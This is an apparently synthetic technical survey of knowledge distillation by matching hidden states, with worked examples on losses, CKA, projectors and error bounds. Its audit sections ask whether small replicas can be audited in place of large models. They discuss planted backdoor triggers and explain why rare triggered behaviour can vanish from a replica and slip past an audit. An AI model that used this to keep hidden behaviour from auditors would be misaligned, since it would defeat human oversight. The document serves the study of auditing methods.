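# Knowledge distillation by matching hidden states, and whether small replicas of large models can be audited in their place

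## Teachers, students, hidden states and audits

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate an already trained network, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and companies distil models mainly to save money, because a small model that behaves much like a large one costs less to run. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) describes another use, in which researchers distil a network too complicated to interpret into something simpler, such as a decision tree, and study that instead. In a more ambitious version, the student is still a neural network, but it learns to reproduce the teacher's internal activations as well as its answers. An inspector might then be able to learn about the large original by examining the small copy, or replica.

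### From model compression to released models

In the mid-2000s, the best classifiers were often ensembles, which combined the predictions of hundreds or thousands of models. They were too large for a hearing aid and too slow for a search engine. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) addressed this problem by training small networks to copy the ensembles. As Ba and Caruana explain in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, the method is to pass unlabelled data through the large model, record its scores, and train a small model on those scores instead of the original labels. Small networks with a thousandth of the parameters were often as accurate as the ensembles they copied.

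In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the name "distillation" and the form of it most people now use. They argued that a student can learn from the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers. For example, a classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far larger one than it gives to a carrot. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors, while a smaller one made 146 when trained only on the labels and 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images, so its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the teacher gave that digit on images of other digits. After they adjusted a single bias term, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

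Developers now distil models that they release to the public. Google DeepMind trained every model in its Gemma 3 family this way, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). For each token (a word or piece of a word), the student learns from 256 sampled entries in the teacher's list of probabilities, which covers a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues made three students of up to 4 billion parameters from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. They stored the teacher's top 256 probabilities for each of 1.7 trillion tokens, which filled about 1.5 petabytes of disk. The whole project took less than 12% of the computation that had gone into the teacher. Developers now use distillation to merge skills as well as to shrink models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten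 specialist teachers, in mathematics, coding and other domains, and distilling them all into one student.

All three recipes copy the teacher's outputs and put no constraint on how the student arrives at them.

### The task loss and the output-matching loss

A loss is a number that training pushes down. The ordinary one, the task loss, involves no teacher. For a language model reading tokens t₁ to tₙ it is

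L(task) = −(1/(n−1)) Σᵢ log pᵢ[tᵢ₊₁]

where pᵢ[tᵢ₊₁] is the probability that the model, at position i, gave to the token that actually came next. For a classifier it is simply minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label.

Output matching needs one more ingredient. A network first produces a raw score zᵢ, a logit, for each possible answer, and then converts the logits to probabilities:

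pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The number τ is the temperature. In normal use it is 1, and raising it flattens the probabilities, so that the unlikely answers become visible. The loss then measures how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the notation of Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, slightly simplified:

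KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log( p(x)/q(x) )

L(output) = τ² · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student), averaged over positions

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Hinton and colleagues worked out that the training signal from softened probabilities shrinks roughly as 1/τ². The factor τ² corrects for this, since otherwise changing the temperature would also change the teacher's weight in the total loss. Some papers, including *Gemma 2* (2024), use cross-entropy instead of KL. The two differ by a term that depends only on the teacher, so they train the student identically. Most recipes combine the losses as (1−α)·L(task) + α·L(output), and Panferov and colleagues set α to 0.9.

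To see what the second loss adds, suppose a teacher and a student must choose among three labels for a picture of a car. The student gives "car" the same probability as the teacher does, but ranks the two wrong labels in the opposite order.

| | Car | Truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Student's logits | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Teacher's probabilities, τ = 1 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
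| Student's probabilities, τ = 1 | 0.950 | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| Teacher's probabilities, τ = 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student's probabilities, τ = 3 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

The task loss is 0.051 for both networks, since both put 0.950 on the right label. The output-matching loss is 0.135 at τ = 1. At τ = 3 the KL divergence is 0.155, and multiplying by τ² = 9 gives a loss of 1.39. The size of the gradient on the student's "truck" logit, which is τ times the gap between the two probabilities, rises from 0.045 to 0.46. The higher temperature therefore makes training act about ten times more strongly on the confusion with "truck", which the task loss barely affects.

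### Hidden states and how to compare them

A transformer (the design behind current language models) turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in the list, and the list after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. The length of the list is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth. The remaining layers, which turn the hidden state into an output, are the hidden state's reader.

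Hidden-state matching trains the student to reproduce the teacher's lists of numbers, an approach that began with a 2015 method named FitNets. The student's lists differ in length from the teacher's, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The teacher of Guigon and colleagues, for example, has 34 layers and a width of 2,560, while their students have either 18 layers and a width of 640 or 26 layers and a width of 1,152. Most recipes therefore train a small map, called a projector, to convert the student's states to the teacher's dimensions. It is also not obvious which student layer to match to which teacher layer, since the number of layers varies and doesn't always increase with model size. In the Apertus family, the half-billion-parameter student has 20 layers and the student three times its size has 16.

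A distillation method can store a teacher's hidden states without training the student to match them. *DeepSeek-V4* caches its teachers' last hidden states only because they take less room than full lists of output probabilities, which the training code rebuilds from the hidden states when needed. The loss still compares the student's outputs with the teachers'.

To measure likeness after training, researchers often use centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, put forward for comparing networks. Run the same n inputs through both networks. Write the student's hidden states at one layer as the rows of a table X, and the teacher's as the rows of a table Y, and subtract from each column its mean. Then

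CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. One can also read the formula as a comparison of comparisons: for each network, tabulate how similar every pair of inputs looks from inside, then ask how well the two tabulations line up. Both have n rows and n columns whatever the widths, which is why CKA needs no projector. Rotating either set of hidden states, or scaling it uniformly, leaves the score unchanged.

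Suppose the teacher's layer has two features, with values (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) on four inputs, and the student's layer has only the first. The numerator of CKA is 16 and the denominator is 4 × 5.66, so CKA is 0.71 even though the student's layer has no trace of the second feature. The score also doesn't show whether the parts of the two models that read these layers use them in the same way.

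### Equal scores, equal answers, equal workings

People who call a student "as good as" its teacher usually mean it gets the same score on a test. That is a weak kind of match, because a student and its teacher can each get two of four yes-or-no questions right while giving different answers to all four.

| Question | Correct answer | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
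| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no |

Both score 50%, and they never once give the same answer.

Agreement is the share of inputs on which teacher and student give the same answer, right or wrong. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, call it fidelity and distinguish it from accuracy. Higher accuracy can even mean lower fidelity, since a student that scores higher than its teacher on a test has failed to copy it. Accurate models also agree on many inputs without any copying. In an example from Stanton and colleagues, a model with 95% accuracy must agree with an unrelated 75% model on at least 70% of inputs, and can agree with a 55% model on at most 60%. To account for this, they distil a second student from an independently trained teacher. If that student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement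 comes from general competence and is little evidence of copying.

The problem is worse for anyone looking for faults. If teacher and student both score 95%, they must agree on at least 90% of inputs, but the student may be wrong on an entirely different 5% and so reproduce none of the teacher's mistakes. An auditor would want the student to meet Ba and Caruana's standard for a perfect mimic, which makes the same predictions and the same mistakes as its teacher.

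A student can agree with its teacher on every example in a test set and still compute its answers differently. Suppose one model decides on loans from the applicant's income and another from the applicant's postcode. In a town where the rich all live on the same few streets, the two models give the same answers, but they would disagree about a rich applicant from a poor street. For the student's internal computation to be the same as the teacher's, it would have to compute the same intermediate quantities and use them for the same purposes. This has to be a matter of degree, since an 18-layer student cannot repeat the computation of a 34-layer teacher step for step.

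### What an audit is, and what would make one easier

An audit is an examination of a model for unwanted behaviours. The auditor can question the model, inspect its hidden states and components, or do both. Questioning alone is known to be weak at finding behaviours that appear only when the input contains a rare pattern, called a trigger. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) planted triggers in teachers built on Gemma 3. Each teacher gave the planted response at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present and at most 0.5% of the time when it was not. An auditor who asked one of these teachers a thousand questions without the trigger would therefore expect to see the planted response at most five times.

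"Easier to audit" could mean, among other things, that an audit takes less compute. Guigon and colleagues' smaller student has 123 million parameters, while the teacher has 3.4 billion. The compute needed to run a model grows roughly with its size, so an auditor could try about 27 inputs on the student with the compute needed for one on the teacher. That matters a lot when the audit is a program that tries millions of candidate triggers.

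It could also mean that investigators can trace a larger share of the model's behaviour to parts whose function they know. Small size helps because there are fewer parts, but it may also hurt if a narrow network has to use the same parts for several jobs.

The most direct meaning is that auditors find more of the flaws that are there. The test is to plant a known flaw in a teacher, distil a replica from it, give the teacher to some auditors and the replica to others, and count how many in each group find the flaw. The flaw must be planted before distillation, because planting it directly in the small model would show only that small models are easy to search, not whether the flaw survives the copying.

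### The argument in two steps

Auditing a replica in place of its teacher makes sense only if the replica is easier to examine and if what an auditor finds in it, or fails to find, also holds for the teacher.

Neither claim is much use alone. An exact copy of the teacher satisfies the second perfectly, but the auditor could just as well examine the original. A ten-line decision rule is easy to examine, but if it departs from the teacher wherever the teacher misbehaves, the audit will miss the misbehavior. The claims also conflict, because the auditor won't see whatever the student leaves out to stay small and readable.

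How much likeness the second claim requires depends on what the audit turns up. Suppose it turns up a flaw: some odd phrase makes the replica produce dangerous instructions. The auditor can type the phrase into the teacher and look. A false alarm costs one run of the large model, so a replica whose flaws carried over only one time in ten might still earn its keep as a source of leads. (A finding about workings, say that the replica decides by postcode, takes more effort to confirm, because someone then has to intervene inside the teacher.)

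When an audit of the replica finds no flaws, the auditor has no specific input to test on the teacher. Concluding that the teacher is also free of flaws is a claim about every input, including those nobody tried, and it holds only if each flaw in the teacher would have left a visible flaw in the replica. Ordinary measurements of agreement provide little support for that assumption. Boix-Adserà defines the error of a distilled model as the probability that it differs from the original on an input drawn from a given distribution. If a trigger appears in one input in a million, a replica that lacks the triggered behaviour but otherwise matches the teacher has an error of 0.0001%. If the two models are compared on 100,000 random inputs, there is a 90% chance that the trigger never appears and measured agreement is 100%.

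Matching hidden states gives the student thousands of numbers to reproduce per token, whereas matching answers gives it only one. The hope is that a student that has learned the teacher's internal computations will also behave like the teacher on inputs that neither the trainers nor the auditors thought of. However, the student is trained on the teacher's hidden states only for the distillation data. If that data contains no trigger, the student is never trained to copy the states that a trigger produces, and any resemblance on triggered inputs has to come from mechanisms that the teacher also uses for ordinary inputs.

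## How a student is trained to match hidden states

Developers who match hidden states add a term to the student's loss that measures the distance between its hidden states and the teacher's. Guigon and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept their version fairly simple, so it is a good example to work through.

### One recipe, step by step

The middle layer of the teacher, layer 17 of 34, is paired with the middle layer of each student, which is layer 9 of 18 in one and layer 13 of 26 in the other.

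The simplest projector is a table W of learned weights. For the smaller student, W has 2,560 rows and 640 columns, and multiplying the student's hidden state by W gives a vector as long as the teacher's hidden state. Training adjusts these 1.6 million weights together with the student's own. Developers usually discard the projector after training because the student runs without it. An auditor would want to keep it because it translates a direction in the student's hidden states into a direction in the teacher's.

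A linear projector can't make up for the student's smaller width. It turns the student's 640 numbers into vectors that span at most 640 of the teacher's 2,560 dimensions. If the teacher's hidden states vary in more directions than that, the student can't match all of the variation, however long it trains.

The two networks also differ in scale. The numbers in a Gemma model's hidden states can grow a lot with depth. Guigon and colleagues measured a mean squared magnitude of about 300,000 in the middle of the teacher, against about 100,000 in the middle of Google's own pretrained 18-layer model. A student with few layers can't easily reach the teacher's scale, and a plain squared error would keep penalising it for that. They therefore divide each hidden state by its length before comparing. Writing h_T and h_S for the teacher's and student's hidden states, the loss for one token is

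L(hidden) = ‖ h_T/‖h_T‖ − W·h_S/‖W·h_S‖ ‖² / 2560

Suppose the teacher's hidden state is (3, 4). A projected student state of (1.5, 2) points in the same direction but is half as long, and its squared error is 6.25. A state of (4, 3) has the right length but points in a different direction, and its squared error is 2. If all three states are scaled to length 1, the errors become 0 and 0.08, so the ranking reverses. The squared error between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Squared error on normalised states is therefore twice the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ.

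The new term then has to join the other losses. Most recent recipes add everything together and train once:

L = β·L(task) + α·L(output) + γ·L(hidden)

The older method has two phases:

Phase 1: minimise L(hidden), training the projector and the student's layers up to the matched one

Phase 2: minimise (1−α)·L(task) + α·L(output), training the whole student

Guigon and colleagues tried both, and with equal compute neither gave consistently better test results than output matching. They spent between 1% and 5% of the compute on phase 1. For the smaller student, each token in phase 1 takes 44% of the compute it takes in ordinary training, because the upper layers and the output layer are not used.

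The phase 2 loss does not keep the student's hidden states close to the teacher's, so they can drift away from the starting point that matching gave them. The combined loss penalises this drift until the last step, which matters if the student is meant to be a replica.

Matching hidden states also takes more storage than matching outputs. Developers often run the teacher once over the training text and save the results. Outputs compress well because a few tokens usually hold nearly all the probability, and Guigon and colleagues kept only the 128 most probable of 32,000 tokens. They could not shorten the hidden states this way and had to keep all 2,560 numbers per token for the one layer they stored. At two bytes per number, that layer's hidden states for the 168 billion tokens of their longest runs would fill about 860 terabytes, and those of all 34 layers would fill about 29 petabytes.

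### From FitNets to MiniLM

Hidden-state matching began as an aid to training. In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) wanted students that were thinner than their teachers but deeper. Deep, thin networks were very hard to train at the time, so they used the two-phase method. They called the teacher's hidden state a "hint" and used a small learned network to predict it from the student's middle layer. With a limit of 30 million multiplications per image, they could train networks of at most five layers on labels alone and seven with output matching, but they trained 13-layer networks with hints.

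Hints had a smaller effect on accuracy. On handwritten digits, a student with about 8% of the teacher's parameters had an error rate of 1.9% when trained on labels and 0.65% with output matching. Adding hints lowered it to 0.51%, a difference of 14 images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, hints raised the accuracy of a seven-layer student from 89.45% to 90.1%.

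To test whether any guidance in the middle of the network would do as well, Romero and colleagues also trained their 19-layer student with the correct labels as an extra target at every layer. It reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 91.61% when the teacher's hidden state was the hint, so the hidden states carried useful information that the labels lacked. The teacher scored 90.18%, so the best student must have disagreed with it on at least 143 of the 10,000 test images.

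Later researchers changed what the student had to match. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) lists attention transfer (2017) among the early extensions. In that method, an image classifier learns to match maps of where in the picture the teacher's layers respond most strongly. In 2019, patient knowledge distillation applied hidden-state matching to BERT, Google's 2018 language model. According to *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020), its loss is the squared error between normalised hidden states. The method matched several evenly spaced teacher layers at once and had no projector, so the student had to be as wide as the teacher.

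Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) also kept the teacher's width and halved the number of layers, from 12 to 6, in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. Their loss has three parts: the task loss, output matching, and a cosine term that aligns the directions of the hidden states. Because the widths were equal, they could initialize the student with a copy of every second layer of the teacher. They removed each component of this method in turn and measured the change in the average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. The student trained with the full method scored 77.0, compared with 79.5 for BERT.

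| Ingredient removed | Change in GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Task loss | −0.31 |
| Cosine term on hidden states | −1.46 |
| Output matching | −2.96 |
| Copied teacher layers (random start instead) | −3.69 |

The hidden-state term helped about half as much as output matching. Copying the teacher's layers into the student helped most, but this isn't possible when the student is narrower than the teacher.

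*TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019) made the student narrower than the teacher. Its smallest student has 4 layers and a width of 312, compared with BERT's 12 layers and width of 768, so a learned linear projector maps the student's hidden states to the teacher's width. The student also learns to match the teacher's attention. In each layer of a transformer, every token gets a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first takes in. The student is trained with squared error to reproduce the teacher's whole table of query–key scores, along with its hidden states.

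When Jiao and colleagues removed both the attention and the hidden-state losses from TinyBERT's training, the student's average score fell from 75.6 to 56.3. The attention loss accounted for more of this drop than the hidden-state loss. The drop probably overstates the benefit of copying the teacher's internals, because TinyBERT's training begins with a long stage on general text that has no output matching. Without the two internal losses, only a loss on the input embeddings remains in that stage, so the student would have learned very little from it. DistilBERT's ablation is a better guide to what the hidden-state loss adds when output matching is already there.

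*MiniLM* (2020) needs neither a projector nor a choice of layer pairs, because it uses only the teacher's last layer and matches relations between tokens. These relations are the attention weights and a table of how similar each token's value vector is to every other token's. A text of 100 tokens gives a 100-by-100 table, whatever the width of the network. For a six-layer student, matching this table worked better than squared error on the values themselves, by 72.4 to 71.4 on a question-answering test and by 0.2 points on two classification tasks. Using only the last layer also worked better than matching layer by layer. *MiniLMv2* (2020) extended the tables to queries and keys, and found that the last layer was the best to copy from base-sized BERT, while an upper-middle layer was better in larger teachers.

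A 2023 method by Liang and colleagues returned to matching hidden states, but first trained a filter to pick out the information that matters for a particular task. The student then matched the filtered hidden states. According to Guigon and colleagues, this was the only work before theirs to try hidden-state matching on models that generate text one token at a time, as current chatbots do. The teacher was a 12-layer GPT-2, and the student was a 6-layer GPT-2 that started from copied layers.

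### Recent alternatives to the projector

Squared error after a learned projection is still the standard way to handle unequal widths, as *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) notes before proposing distances based on rotations and on tables of similarities. Dasgupta and Cohn (2025), in *Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching*, use CKA, the similarity score introduced above, as a loss:

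L(hidden) = 1 − √CKA(X, Y)

CKA is meant for a whole dataset, and an estimate from one small batch is noisy. Dasgupta and Cohn therefore sum the covariance tables from several batches before computing CKA. They compared their loss with two alternatives, a linear projector and no hidden-state term, using students of BART, a 440-million-parameter model that writes summaries. The scores below are ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap of word pairs with a reference summary. The teacher scored 21.8.

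| Student's parameters | No hidden-state term | Projector | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 13.5 | 12.7 | 15.0 |
| 100 million | 15.1 | 14.1 | 16.5 |
| 140 million | 17.6 | 17.7 | 18.7 |
| 239 million | 20.3 | 20.7 | 21.3 |

The projector lowered the student's performance when the student was less than about a third of the teacher's size, while CKA helped at every size. In English-to-Romanian translation, the smallest student scored 8.8 without a hidden-state term, 8.0 with a projector and 18.7 with CKA. However, Dasgupta and Cohn gave every loss the same weight. The CKA loss always lies between 0 and 1, but the projector's squared error has no upper limit, so the projector might have done better with a smaller weight.

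CKA has two drawbacks for training a replica. First, a low loss can hide a missing feature. In the earlier example, the student lacked one of the teacher's two features entirely, yet CKA was 0.71 and this loss would be only 0.16. Second, CKA doesn't provide a map between the two sets of hidden states, so an auditor who found a suspicious direction in the student would have to fit one to look for that direction in the teacher.

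Saadi and Wang (2026), in *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?*, argue that a student shouldn't try to match the whole hidden state, because much of it has little effect on the output. Their method, Flex-KD, scores each of the teacher's coordinates by how strongly the output responds to it:

Gᵢ = average over the training data of | ∂f/∂hᵢ |

Here hᵢ is the i-th number in the teacher's hidden state and f is the sum of the log-probabilities the teacher outputs. For a student of width 768, Flex-KD keeps the teacher's 768 highest-scoring coordinates and trains each student coordinate to correlate with one of them. To test the scores, Saadi and Wang deleted coordinates from the teacher. On three language tasks, deleting the lowest-scoring half changed performance very little, while deleting even a modest share of the highest-scoring ones ruined it.

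With the 80-million-parameter BART student, Flex-KD matched only the final encoder and decoder layers but scored 15.96 on the summarisation test in the table above, compared with 15.0 for CKA. On five GLUE tasks, a GPT-2 student averaged 81.52 with output matching alone, 81.47 with a projector, 81.55 with CKA and 82.03 with Flex-KD. Projectors did better in Saadi and Wang's instruction-following test with a Llama student, where adding one raised the average score from 23.86 to 25.44, close to Flex-KD's 25.77.

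This selection is sensible for compression but risky for auditing. G is an average over ordinary training data, so a coordinate that affects the output only when a rare trigger is present would score close to zero, and Flex-KD would drop it.

Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, start from the observation that a student trained only on outputs resembles its teacher at the last layer and diverges noticeably at the layers before it. To compare those layers they use the logit lens, a tool from interpretability research. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and applies the model's final step early, turning the state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If teacher and student share a vocabulary, the two lists have the same length whatever the widths. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

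JSD(p, q) = ½·KL(p ‖ m) + ½·KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

This measure treats teacher and student symmetrically, unlike ordinary KL divergence, so it penalises the student both for giving a token too little probability and for giving it too much. Dhakal and colleagues distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into one of 120 million, pairing five of the student's layers with five of the teacher's. The student's average ROUGE-L score on five instruction-following tests was 21.12, compared with 20.38 for squared error on hidden states and 17.56 for the same recipe with no intermediate matching. Matching one middle layer gave 20.62, and matching two, three or four layers did slightly worse than matching one.

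The logit lens gives most weight to what a hidden state would predict if the network stopped there. Middle layers also hold information that later layers need but that has little to do with the next token yet. This loss would barely distinguish two hidden states that differ only in such information.

Brown and Russell use the teacher's hidden states but don't train the student to match them. They train a small classifier, or probe, to predict the correct answer from the hidden states, then train the student on the probe's answers. On a set of algebra problems, the probe was right 52% of the time and the teacher 45%. Training on the probe's answers makes the student more accurate but less faithful to the teacher, because the probe corrects some of the mistakes an auditor would be looking for.

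### Does it matter which layers are paired?

Most recipes pair layers in order, early with early and late with late. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether the order matters. They distilled 12-layer teachers into 3-layer students and matched outputs in every case. They paired the student's layers with the teacher's in order, in reverse or in a shuffled order, or paired them all with the teacher's middle layer. Some students started from random weights and others from copied teacher layers. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and BLEU scores for English-to-Romanian translation.

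| Pairing | MNLI, random start | MNLI, copied layers | Translation, random start | Translation, copied layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 63.2 | 77.4 | 8.02 | 22.36 |
| In order | 72.5 | 79.7 | 18.13 | 22.65 |
| In reverse | 69.3 | 79.2 | 17.15 | 21.57 |
| Shuffled | 71.2 | 79.3 | 16.70 | 22.04 |
| All with the middle layer | 74.0 | 79.4 | 17.16 | 21.89 |

When the student started from random weights, every kind of matching helped a great deal on both tasks, and pairing layers in reverse order gave most of the benefit of pairing them in order. When the student started with layers copied from the teacher, the gains were small, and in translation only pairing in order did better than no matching. The clearest exception was a data-to-text task, where students started from random weights scored 38.76 without matching and between 32 and 34 with it. Yu and colleagues suspect that overfitting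 caused the drop.

One proposed explanation for the general pattern is geometric. The directions from the student's hidden state to those of two different teacher layers usually differ by less than 90 degrees, so matching either layer moves the student in roughly the same direction.

The choice of which layers to match may matter more in other settings. Jiao and colleagues saw differences of one or two points between pairings for TinyBERT. *CompoDistill* (2025), which matches attention in models that handle images as well as text, got its best results by matching groups of layers. Sampling the teacher's layers evenly worked less well, as did pairing each student layer with the most similar teacher layer that kept the order intact.

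The result from the reversed students is the most informative for auditing. Their loss rewarded them for producing the teacher's late hidden states first and its early ones last, an order that does not repeat the teacher's computation. Their test scores still rose almost as much as those of students matched in order. A higher test score after hidden-state matching is therefore weak evidence that the student has learned to compute its answers the way the teacher does.

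## Mathematical results on what matching can guarantee

A student can give exactly its teacher's answers and still have a large hidden-state loss, and it can also give wrong answers with a loss of zero. Both facts follow from an argument about rotations that Han (2026) uses in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* to show that the individual numbers in a teacher's hidden state are partly arbitrary.

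### The rotation argument

Suppose the first step of the reader multiplies the hidden state h by a table of weights R. Let Q be a rotation and Qᵀ its transpose, which undoes it, so that QᵀQ leaves every vector unchanged. Now replace h with Qh and R with RQᵀ. The reader's first step then gives

(RQᵀ)(Qh) = R(QᵀQ)h = Rh

which is what it gave before. All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the output is the same on every input.

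Suppose the teacher's hidden state on some input is (1, −2), and its reader takes the first number as the score for "yes" and the second as the score for "no". Student A's hidden states are the teacher's rotated by a quarter turn, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Its reader is rotated the same way, so it takes the second number as the score for "yes" and the negative of the first as the score for "no". Student B has the teacher's hidden states but student A's reader.

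| | Hidden state | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Answer | Squared error of hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | yes | – |
| Student A | (2, 1) | 1 | −2 | yes | 10 |
| Student B | (1, −2) | −2 | −1 | no | 0 |

Squared error ranks the two students in the wrong order. CKA gives both a perfect score of 1, because rotations don't affect it.

Han ran the same check on trained networks. In a small network without normalisation, rotating the hidden states and the reader together changed the outputs by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Rotating only the hidden states changed the outputs by as much as 25.5.

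A projector solves student A's problem. If the projector learns Qᵀ, it turns student A's hidden states back into the teacher's and the loss falls to zero. Han recommends keeping the projector simple, because a deep network could produce a low loss by constructing the teacher's features from student states that lack them.

Student B needs a different remedy, which is to train its reader. Output matching does this, and a loss on hidden states alone does not. (Han's own students broke down when trained only on hidden states.)

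Han calls matching without a projector "ill-posed" because the loss penalises students that work just as well as the ones it favours. This is true, but matching can still work when the student is as wide as its teacher, because the student can adopt the teacher's coordinates and learn to use them. DistilBERT had those coordinates from the start because it began with copies of the teacher's layers.

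In a transformer, a normalisation step before each block divides the hidden state by its length and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Rotating the state preserves its length but mixes its coordinates, so each gain then multiplies a mixture instead of the coordinate it was learned for. Han therefore treats the argument as exact for transformers only under special rotations, such as flipping signs, and as approximate under the rest.

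In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) remove this obstacle by multiplying the gains into the next table of weights before rotating. The normalisation step then only divides by length, and they prove that any rotation leaves the network's output unchanged. An older kind of normalisation, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and a general rotation doesn't preserve that direction. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore fold the subtraction into the neighbouring weights too. The same rotation still has to apply from the first layer to the last, because every layer adds to the same running list of numbers.

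Coordinate 412 of the teacher need not correspond to coordinate 412 of the student, or to any other single coordinate, so an auditor has to use the projector to compare the two.

### What a small hidden error guarantees

There is also a positive result, and it concerns the teacher's own reader. Call this reader g, and suppose it has Lipschitz constant K, meaning that moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than K times that distance. Write h_T(x) and h_S(x) for the teacher's and student's hidden states on input x, and P for the projector. Feed the projected student state to the teacher's reader. By the definition of K,

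‖g(P·h_S(x)) − g(h_T(x))‖ ≤ K · ‖P·h_S(x) − h_T(x)‖

Since g(h_T(x)) is the teacher's output, the output error on an input is at most K times the hidden error on that input. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves a similar bound for "stitched" networks, in which a linear map joins the first part of one network to the last part of another.

The bound can guarantee that the replica gives the same answer as the teacher. An output error of a given length can change the gap between two logits by at most √2 times that length. If the teacher's highest logit leads the next by m, the answer therefore stays the same as long as the output error is below m/√2. With K = 10 and a lead of 3, a hidden-state error below 0.21 is small enough.

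But K may be enormous. *Few Shot Network Compression via Cross Distillation* (2019) bounds a compressed network's final error by tracking each layer's error through the layers above it, each of which can multiply the error by up to its Lipschitz constant. In Guigon and colleagues' set-up, 17 teacher layers sit above the matched one. If each has a constant of 1.1, K is at most about 5. If each has a constant of 2, the bound is 131,072. The true amplification may be far smaller, but this method can't prove that because it multiplies the worst case for every layer.

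The bound also requires the raw distance between hidden states, which a loss on normalised states doesn't control. In the earlier example, the projected state (1.5, 2) has zero normalised loss against the teacher state (3, 4) but is 2.5 away from it.

Moreover, the guarantee covers a hybrid of the student's lower layers and the teacher's upper layers. The student itself has its own reader, r, and its error has two parts:

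‖r(h_S) − g(h_T)‖ ≤ ‖r(h_S) − g(P·h_S)‖ + K · ‖P·h_S − h_T‖

The first part is the disagreement between the two readers when both start from the student's hidden state. Matching hidden states at this layer does not reduce it. For student B, the second part is zero, so the first is the whole error. An auditor could examine the hybrid instead of the student, but the hybrid still runs half of the teacher's layers, so the audit would take about half as much compute as auditing the teacher, not one twenty-seventh.

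Measuring the hidden error on an input requires running the teacher on it, at least up to the matched layer. For other inputs, the auditor has to rely on the average error in training.

### Why a low average doesn't protect rare inputs

Suppose the squared distance between the projected student state and the teacher's averages 0.01 over 10,000 inputs. If the error is spread evenly, every student state lies 0.1 from its target. But the average is also 0.01 if 9,999 states match perfectly and the last is off by a distance of 10, a squared error of 100. With K = 10, the output on that input could be off by 100, enough to change the answer.

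If the average squared error is ε, the squared error on an input that occurs with probability p can be as large as ε/p. For ε = 0.01 and an input that occurs once in a million, the limit is 10,000. The average places no limit on the error for an input that never occurs in the data.

Normalised losses rule out such extreme values, because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. But an average squared distance of 0.01 still allows 25 of the 10,000 projected states to point in exactly the opposite direction from the teacher's.

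Developers could penalise the largest error in each batch instead of the average. That would help with inputs that are rare in the training data, but not with triggers that are missing from it.

### What a narrow student leaves out

The large errors are likely to fall on rare inputs if the student is narrower than the teacher. With a linear projector, a student of width 640 can match at most 640 of the teacher's 2,560 dimensions. Squared error is lowest when these are the directions in which the teacher's states vary most (the leading principal components), and the variance in the other directions remains as error.

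A feature that has size s on a fraction p of inputs and is zero on the rest has variance

s² · p · (1 − p)

A feature of size 1 that is active on half of all inputs has a variance of 0.25. A feature of size 10 that is active on one input in a million has a variance of about 0.0001. If the two features lie in separate directions and the student has room for only one, dropping the common feature adds about 2,500 times as much mean squared error as dropping the rare one. The rare feature would have to be active on about one input in 400 for the two errors to be equal. But on an input where the rare feature is active, a student without it has a squared error of about 100.

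CKA is even less sensitive to the rare feature. If the teacher's layer has just these two features and the student's has only the common one, CKA is 0.99999992.

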